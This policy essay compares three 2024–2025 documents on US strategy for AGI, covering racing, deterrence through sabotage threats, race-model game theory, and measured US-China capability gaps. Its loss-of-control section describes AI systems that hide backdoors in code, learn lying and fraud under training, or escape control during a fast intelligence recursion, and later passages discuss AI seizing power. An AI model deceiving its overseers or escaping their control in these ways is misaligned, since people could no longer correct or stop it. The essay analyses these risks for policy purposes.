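# Deterrence or winning the race: how authors worried about AI catastrophe disagree on US strategy for AGI

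## The documents, their authors and the fears they share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people across almost all mental work. Several of the world's most powerful companies are trying to build it, and since 2024 people in and around Washington have argued over what the United States government should do about that. Some of them share the fear that advanced AI could escape human control, help terrorists kill on a huge scale or make a tyranny permanent, but they disagree about how the government should respond.

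Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that America and its democratic allies must be the first to reach superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, with time to spare. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a bid would provoke sabotage, or end in disaster if it went ahead, and that the great powers should deter one another from making it.

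Both positions combine competition with restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to compete hard by making high-end AI chips at home, adopting AI-enabled weapons and bringing in foreign AI scientists, but they oppose a grab for sole control of superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States seek an agreement with China once it is clear that America will win. It would offer Beijing a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of weapons.

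### Three documents in nine months

Aschenbrenner published his essays, which run to 165 pages, on June 4, 2024. He had spent the previous year at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. By late June, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios (2024) noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. He believed that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming, and he wrote to alert everyone else, including government officials. He urged the government to treat AGI as a matter of national security and predicted that it would have some form of AGI project of its own by 2027 or 2028.

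The second document is the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in October 2000 to report on what trade with China means for American security. The commission sent the report to Congress on November 19, 2024, after six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses. All 12 commissioners voted for it. They made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The first of the ten is that Congress fund a program to reach AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

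The commission recommends a race because it sees AI mainly in terms of competition between the United States and China. The USCC's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), covers AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced batteries, as one of several fields in which a lead would tip the balance of power and bring economic gains for decades. The commissioners found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, with China spending heavily to catch up, and they warned that Chinese progress could weaken deterrence in the Pacific. They do not share the other authors' preoccupation with losing control of AI, which makes their advice easier to explain than that of the other two documents.

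*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. The one-sentence statement ranks reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

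The 2025 paper carries that worry into the language of security policy, and its "expert version" addresses people who work in that field. Hendrycks and colleagues find a precedent for nearly every proposal in the control of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their strategy has three parts:

- **Deterrence.** Major powers threaten to sabotage any AI project that bids for dominance. The authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.
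- **Nonproliferation.** States keep AI chips and dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and small pariah states.
- **Competitiveness.** Each state uses AI to strengthen its own economy and armed forces.

| | Aim | Main means | Attitude to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Reach superintelligence first, with a lead of perhaps two years | Secure AI labs, chip export controls, computing clusters on American soil | Win, then offer China a deal |
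| USCC, November 2024 | Reach AGI first | Multiyear federal contracts and priority supplies for AI companies, stronger export controls | Outcompete China |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | Keep any one state from sole control of superintelligence | Threat of sabotage, controls on chips and AI systems, chip factories at home | Deter China, accept being deterred, work toward inspections |

The documents define AGI differently. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) reads Aschenbrenner's essays as using the term for AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* uses a stricter definition, under which systems must be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to what the other authors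 call superintelligence. This may be why Hendrycks and colleagues describe the commission's plan as a project to build superintelligence, although the recommendation doesn't use that word. The commission's staff repeated the 2024 definition in *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on Chinese AI.

### Machines that do AI research

Both Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, because AI research is mental work done almost entirely on computers, and a capable enough AI could take it over. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

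Hendrycks and colleagues use a more careful term, "intelligence recursion", for fully autonomous research in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation. They use "explosion" only for a recursion that runs fast enough, without soon leveling off, to produce something people could not contain. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

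Aschenbrenner puts numbers on the same idea in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He estimates that better algorithms alone make AI about half an order of magnitude (roughly three times) more efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. A leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred researchers, and he estimates that the chips in service around 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million. If the extra labor sped up progress only tenfold, the 100,000-fold gain would arrive within a year. He compares this gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2023, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, except that this time the starting point would be an expert.

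Aschenbrenner considers computing power the most serious obstacle. Research requires experiments that run on chips, and the automated researchers would have no more chips than the humans they replaced. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet contribute little to the most advanced models, presumably because they lack the computers. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems, or without the labs' accumulated know-how. He adds that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments, because they could check every line of code beforehand and would learn to predict results.

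A second objection is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement may demand more extra research than the last one made available. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improved a hundredfold over four years while the research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold improvement in turn supplies a hundredfold more automated research, progress sustains itself. He rightly calls this napkin math, because the result depends on a guess about how many people at a lab were doing relevant work, adjusted for how good they were. He mainly expects vastly superhuman systems to follow automated researchers within a year or at most a few years, and superintelligence to arrive by the end of the decade.

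The 2025 paper's argument doesn't require progress this fast. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, could put one country far enough ahead to dominate the others even if it never became explosive.

### An end to nuclear deterrence

Nuclear powers have avoided attacking one another in part because of mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Each side could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by striking first. States hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that some will survive a first strike.

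Both sets of authors think superintelligence might expose those hiding places. It could also produce missile defenses good enough to stop whatever weapons were left. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "strategic monopoly", a position from which one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", a lesser advantage in which new cyberweapons or drones let a state subdue its enemies even though their nuclear deterrents remain intact.

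*Situational Awareness* makes a similar forecast with more confidence. Aschenbrenner imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones that find and disable nuclear forces, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He reasons that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might give as large an advantage as the coalition's.

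The comparison with Iraq supports only the claim that better technology can defeat a conventional army. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat doesn't show whether any technology could safely disarm a country that has them. On that question, both documents offer conjecture about future sensors and drones. Hendrycks's group mostly writes that such disarmament "could" or "might" be possible, while Aschenbrenner thinks it likely.

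A government with such power could also use it against its own people. Aschenbrenner describes robot soldiers and police who obey a single leader absolutely, which would prevent the kinds of coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn of a totalitarian regime, built on AI surveillance, that nobody could overthrow.

### Losing control of AI

These authors use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, gives the more technical account in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *Superalignment*. Developers steered the models of 2024 largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training strengthens the behavior they rated well. The method fails when people cannot judge the outputs.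 If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained a security backdoor, so the ratings would provide no useful signal. If developers trained such a system by trial and error to run a business at a profit, training would reinforce lying and fraud, because they are sometimes profitable, and the people in charge would not notice.

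Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways humanity could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might hand over more and more decisions because any competitor that refused would fall behind, until nobody could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. A single person might deliberately release a powerful AI with no safeguards. Or a recursion might advance too quickly for the precautions around it. They are most pessimistic about the recursion. If people start one at full speed, they consider loss of control "highly likely and the default", and they doubt that humanity would get a second try.

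Aschenbrenner fears much the same catastrophes as Hendrycks's group but ranks them differently. He expects the technical problem of making superintelligence reliably do what its makers intend to be solvable, though the prospect of solving it during an intelligence explosion terrifies him. He thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, ruinous wars and dangers nobody has thought of, and he warns against underrating authoritarian rule.

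### Terrorists, stolen models and chips

Both lists include terrorism. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues ask what a similar group could do with an AI that explained how to design a pathogen, obtain the materials and spread the result. They think attackers would have the advantage, because a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and because power grids and waterworks often run software with flaws that go unfixed for years.

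Aschenbrenner, too, fears that terrorists could obtain cheap new bioweapons, and he dwells on the risk of hostile states stealing AI systems. A trained AI system consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the system. He imagines North Korea, which the US government says already has a bioweapons program, putting millions of stolen superintelligences to work on it.

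These fears lead both to recommend tighter security at AI companies and controls on chips. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner warned that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months unless they "rapidly and radically" tightened security. He also praised the export controls that limit China's access to advanced American chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat such chips like enriched uranium, with a license for each sale, inspectors who check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be, and built-in software that can disable smuggled chips. Even the USCC agrees on this much, and asks for more export inspectors and analysts.

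Aschenbrenner wants security measures chiefly to stop China from catching up, since a stolen algorithm would wipe out the lead his whole plan depends on. Hendrycks's group, by contrast, presents its controls mainly as a way to keep AI from terrorists and pariah states, a goal it believes Washington and Beijing share.

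## How a lead over rivals is meant to buy safety

Aschenbrenner wants America to win partly because he fears a close race. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, so no great power can accept coming second. He thinks China can compete by building faster and by stealing technology it has not invented. If the two countries are only months apart, he expects that neither will dare to stop and fix an AI system that behaves dangerously. A country with what he calls a "healthy lead" could stop to fix the system and still finish first.

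### China's way back into the race

Aschenbrenner bases the military step on the comparison with the Gulf War, from which he concludes that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. He adds that a few months might be enough if AI systems quickly automate AI research, because one side could then have far superhuman systems while the other still had roughly human-level ones.

Aschenbrenner disagreed with the view, common in 2024, that American export controls on chips had put China out of contention. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He thought China could afford that, since making the processor itself accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges, and chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center. He worried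 more about electricity, because the trillion-dollar computing cluster he expects would need about 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

That leaves algorithms, where he expected Western labs to stay well ahead. He guessed that their advantage might soon be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even 100 times larger. He assumed algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a tenfold edge amounts to a lead of about two years. But he thought China could easily steal the algorithms. Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs, so they would need only the recipe, which he said "could be conveyed in a one-hour call".

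### Two years against two months

Aschenbrenner suggests that safety might require a delay of, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or a shift of much of the computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, well within the range he considers decisive. It could even pause for a year. But if its lead were only two months, a six-month pause would put it four months behind, unless its rival paused too. If automated researchers speed up progress tenfold, as he supposes, those four months would bring as much progress as 40 months did before.

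This subtraction assumes that the rival has to do its own research. If a spy copies the weights of the leading system, the lead disappears, whether it was two months or two years. The rival still needs enough chips to run the copy, but Aschenbrenner expects China to have them. He fears that China could then overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. A pause increases the danger, because a stolen copy stays up to date while the leader isn't improving the original.

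### The race as a mathematical model

A decade earlier, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had formalized much the same intuition. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

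When one team succeeds, it gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster gives everybody 0. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best two differ in capability by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own to *s* − Δ, which is then its probability of success. If it holds back, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams, for an average of *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* × *e* is greater than Δ. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't give the runner-up a reason to overtake, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

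Aschenbrenner's figures fit this formula if full precautions take six months, so that six months of lead count as one unit. A two-year lead is then four units, and the leader takes every precaution even at full enmity. With a two-month lead, or a third of a unit, the leader's safety level at full enmity is one third, and the race has a two-in-three chance of ending in disaster. Halving the enmity would double the safety level to two thirds, just as doubling the lead would. This is a problem for a strategy that pursues the lead and takes the enmity for granted.

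Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. In their model, with two teams at full enmity and capability mattering about as much as precautions, the chance of disaster is one half if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to two thirds if every team knows every team's capability, because teams take fewer precautions when they can see how close the race is.

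The model is deliberately simple. It assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, ignores how the race unfolds over time, and excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Its teams also can't steal from, attack or bargain with one another, and their capabilities never change. The model can therefore show how much caution a given lead allows, but not whether racing produces a lead.

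### Whether racing provokes the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. One of their reasons is that a government sprinting toward AGI gives its rival grounds to fear domination and to conclude that mutual restraint is hopeless. An American sprint might therefore start the race that its supporters want to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no true race to AGI under way in 2025. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies released many leading models as "open weights" that anyone could download.

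Testimony about China's goals gives this some support. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that policymakers in Beijing were not aiming for AGI. He said they wanted to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and public services, though the armed forces and security agencies also planned to use it.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to wake up to AGI, but he expected it to do so whatever Washington did. He thought AI that writes software and companies worth $10 trillion would alert the Party, because nobody can hide them. He concluded that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

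Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They revise the payoffs to reflect their own objections. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead propose a "trust dilemma", in which each side would hold back if it could be confident that the other would.

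| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum state it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The same after their objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The revised payoffs in the middle row weaken the case for racing less than they seem to. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is never worse as long as the rival's decision is fixed. The objection works only if American restraint makes China much less likely to race. If China is certain to race when America does, then on these numbers holding back is the better bet only if it cuts the chance of a Chinese race to less than two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the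 exact values. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is sure to race, and reply that no rival ever is.

Katzke and Futerman's payoffs favor restraint far more. With 10 points for mutual restraint, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But the 10 is an assumption, and another example in their paper favors building. In that example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it refrains, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which a government concerned only with national survival would consider as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for refraining.

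Katzke and Futerman try to avoid this conclusion by adding two dangers that the example leaves out, war and the collapse of democracy at home, and by looking for ways to reduce the 20%. They think a treaty with inspections could reduce it. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for such a treaty fanciful, since a country could cheat and race to superintelligence in secret.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead

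Whoever leads the race can be more cautious without falling behind, but they still have to choose to be. One attempt at caution was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which included Aschenbrenner. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, then disbanded it in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that OpenAI never kept the promise.

One company's broken promise doesn't show that a government would behave the same way. OpenAI had American competitors close behind it, and a lead over China doesn't protect an American company from them. This is one reason Aschenbrenner's plan needs the government project he predicts, whose leaders could use the country's lead to take more time on safety.

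Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that racing erodes the habits of restraint that let a developer stop. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities and hidden aims, and these tests are of little use to a developer that can't stop when one gives a bad result. Racing also leaves less time for study. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it.

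Supporters of racing reasonably reply that slowing down could also delay safety. Alignment research, which aims to make AI do what its makers intend, may depend on studying the most advanced systems, and those systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this reply fairly, but answer that racing also draws people and AI labor away from safety work, and that nobody knows how much safety work is needed.

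They also doubt that alignment is the only work a lead would have to allow time for. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Solving alignment would prevent only one of them, the seizure of power by an AI with the wrong goals. The others are misuse by whoever controls an obedient AI, preventive war, a chain of smaller shocks that ends in social collapse, and a gradual surrender of decisions to machines. Most of these have to be dealt with through laws, treaties and public debate, which can't move a hundred times faster just because chips do. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he wants the lead to provide time for a nonproliferation regime as well as for technical work, and that seems to require a long lead.

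The people who hold the lead might also prefer to use it to seize power rather than to make AI safer. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to overpower China could also overpower the rest of the United States. A race calls for speed and secrecy, so a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment would control that AI with little outside scrutiny, and a coup would become much easier. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone who wields superintelligence will face a "terrible temptation". He hopes the American constitutional tradition will hold, and he trusts it far more than one-party rule in Beijing. That is a sound reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but a much weaker reason to expect the winner to accept limits on its own power.

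### The measured gap in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many test results into one index of ability, found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch's figures predate the strong Chinese releases of mid-2026. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and put it about eight months behind.

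In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects estimated that the US lead had shrunk from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

Kimi K3 did less well on other tests, particularly in hacking, which matters a great deal to Aschenbrenner's military argument. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In tests on 41 real software flaws, it never took full control of the target program, but the best models did so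 on about 20.

Newspapers often report the gap as a small percentage. Stanford's AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Neither figure shows how long China would need to catch up, because a few points on a test can represent a week's work or a year's.

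The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, offers a more useful measure of a lead. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. An AI four months behind can therefore complete tasks only half as long as the leader can. At that rate, a two-year lead would mean the leader could complete tasks 64 times as long, and the 18 months left after a pause would mean tasks about 23 times as long.

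The latest reports, from late November and early December 2026, differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. He named among the causes export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an American model with a lag of 93 days, but was still clearly below the best models. Most of these estimates fall between three and nine months.

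| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Position after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Aschenbrenner's healthy lead | 18 months ahead |
| 14 months | Epoch AI, widest gap since 2023 | 8 months ahead |
| 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 | 2 months ahead |
| 7 months | Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 1 month ahead |
| 3 to 5 months | Interconnects, July 2026 | 1 to 3 months behind |
| 2 months | Aschenbrenner's close race | 4 months behind |

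The United States does not have a healthy lead in Aschenbrenner's sense, and no measurement since 2023 has found one. He was right that China could compete, and this makes his remedy harder to carry out. Uncertainty about the size of the lead is also a problem, because a president who believed the eight-month estimate might approve a six-month pause, which would give China the lead if the true figure were four months.

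In the race model, if full precautions take six months, a seven-month lead is enough for complete safety, because the leader only has to finish first. Aschenbrenner also wants the winner to be far enough ahead to dictate terms, and the one month left over is very little time for that.

His supporters can say that the lead in 2026 reflects the open, leaky industry he wanted to change. These measurements compare released models, which competitors can query and learn from. A secured project would give China much less to copy. Ahmed's report suggests that chip controls have begun to slow China, and stricter ones might slow it further. A lead of a few months could also widen quickly once AI systems take over the research, especially if America has more chips for them to use.

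Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are skeptical on both counts. They place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states, and they don't expect quick fixes to raise companies to level four or five. They also argue that an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely just as it widened the gap, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, because rivals would have time to keep pace or interfere if AI improved gradually. But a sudden leap also gives engineers the least time to work out how to control the result.

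### The temptation to strike first

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project would also face a dilemma over secrecy. If Chinese spies can get in, China keeps pace and the US loses its lead. If they can't, China sees that the US is about to gain the power to disarm it, and may attack the data centers and chip factories while it still can.

They consider three conditions under which the United States might avoid a Chinese attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might conceal its progress, but power consumption, construction, supply chains and the movements of scientists would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it thought it could still win, but that would require a race so close that it left no time for safety. If they are right, a lead long enough to leave time for safety would also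 be enough to provoke an attack.

The best argument against expecting a Chinese strike is that China would be attacking a nuclear power. Bombing American data centers could bring nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but think a government facing permanent subjection might bet that a limited strike, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, would stay limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. A war game is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but this one does show that people playing the part of a government consider attacking.

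Aschenbrenner also warns that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and explains why in the essay's last footnote. He expects every country to be racing toward its own superintelligence, with a short period before the leader pulls away for good. Rivals will then have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters, before it can use superintelligence to build impenetrable missile defenses or swarms of drones. His plan to offer China a deal once victory is certain is partly meant to prevent such last-ditch attacks.

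The timing is difficult, however, because the offer would come when China had the most to fear and the least time left to act. A six-month pause for safety would extend that period by six months unless the leader had already built its defenses. But the leader would have to build them with the same AI systems it had paused to make safe.

Aschenbrenner also worried about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He noted that some analysts expected China to be ready to invade in 2027, the same year he expected AGI. He compared the situation to a hypothetical 1960 in which most of the world's uranium was in Berlin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar concern from the other side of the debate, warning that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

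## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The USCC's commissioners asked Congress for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The whole recommendation takes up one paragraph and two bullet points in the USCC's 2024 chapter on technology.

Under the first bullet point, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually approves funding one year at a time, which fits poorly with power plants and data centers that take several years to build. A multiyear contract lets a company start work with a commitment that extends beyond the current budget.

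Under the second, Congress would have the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating". The government's DO-rated orders come before ordinary commercial orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and its DX-rated orders come before both. A company that receives a DX order for cooling equipment, for example, must generally accept it and make other customers wait if it can't serve everyone on time. The rating only sets the order of delivery, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that it would give AI programs top funding and resources.

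Legal priority over other customers would help the project least with advanced AI chips, the scarcest item, because American law can't compel the factories in Taiwan that make almost all of them. The US government could make Nvidia supply the project first, but that would mostly take chips away from other American AI companies.

The commissioners named no budget, site, deadline or agency to run the program. They also gave no specific investment strategies, as Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that they had left the details to the executive branch. He expected contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had also relied on industry. The original Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, according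 to Hendrycks and colleagues. The same share of the 2024 economy would be a little under $120 billion, far less than the trillions Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend.

The commissioners attached no safety conditions to the money. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He accepted the risks along the way and said people would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, another commissioner, was afraid of complacency while China surged ahead, and wasn't worried that the Trump administration was pulling back from regulation.

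Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million. The test went ahead after calculations put the risk below his limit. Hendrycks and colleagues, who tell this story, worry that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Nobody can yet calculate that risk as the physicists calculated theirs, so even a government that wanted to apply Compton's limit would find it hard.

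### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found none. The few mentions of AGI were all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

The report does contain much about Chinese AI in general. It cites an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese chipmaking since 2014 had passed $150 billion before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion. In 2023 Chinese officials set a target of increasing the country's computing power by 50% in two years. A 2017 plan called for China to lead the world in AI theory and applications by 2030. China's armed forces want AI for unmanned vehicles and decision-making.

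But much of the rest describes a country that was behind and not very well organized. The chapter puts Chinese companies about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years, although by June some analysts thought the best Chinese models matched GPT-4 on some measures. Censorship rules required developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions to show that a model gave politically safe answers. About 50 companies were building models, and the head of Baidu complained that there were too many and they wasted computing power. A government set on reaching AGI first would probably not let 50 companies divide up its scarce chips.

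Lovely read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy. Its target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which is ambitious for an industry but small for a technology that could do most human work. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four and the Americans had dozens.

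He also found mistakes that made him doubt whether anyone with technical knowledge had checked the text. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and their definition of AGI gives two different standards, matching people and surpassing the best of them. The first mistake has no bearing on what China intends. The second is more serious, because Congress would be funding a goal without a clear test of whether anyone had reached it.

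In the commission's defense, a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had surprised them. The commissioners also received classified briefings and put some of what they learned into a classified annex, according to the USCC's summary of the report. The public version therefore may not contain all their evidence.

Kuiken, however, defended the idea without appealing to secret evidence. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He spoke in February 2025, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled American investors and officials. Schriver called the timing helpful.

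This is a sensible reason for vigilance but a weak one for a crash program, because it would justify such a program whatever China was doing. The program would also be a poor precaution if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, an American sprint could persuade China to race.

Evidence from 2026 shows that China is a stronger competitor, but does not clearly show that it is trying to reach AGI first. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models widely because they were cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier. Its investigators concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. They also described free distribution as a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI.

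The USCC's own staff had made the related point in March that Chinese factories using AI produce industrial data, which China can use to build further advantages without the most advanced chips. Both accounts describe China as seeking customers and better factories. Beating China to AGI would be an indirect way to compete with that, unless superintelligence arrives soon enough to make such advantages irrelevant, as Aschenbrenner believes it will.

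### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner had described a government project five months before the commission proposed one. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Project*, he expects officials to change their minds about AI as suddenly as they did about Covid, which they dismissed at first before shutting down the country and spending trillions. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, or after the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading labs. He thinks the project will be under way by 2027 or 2028.

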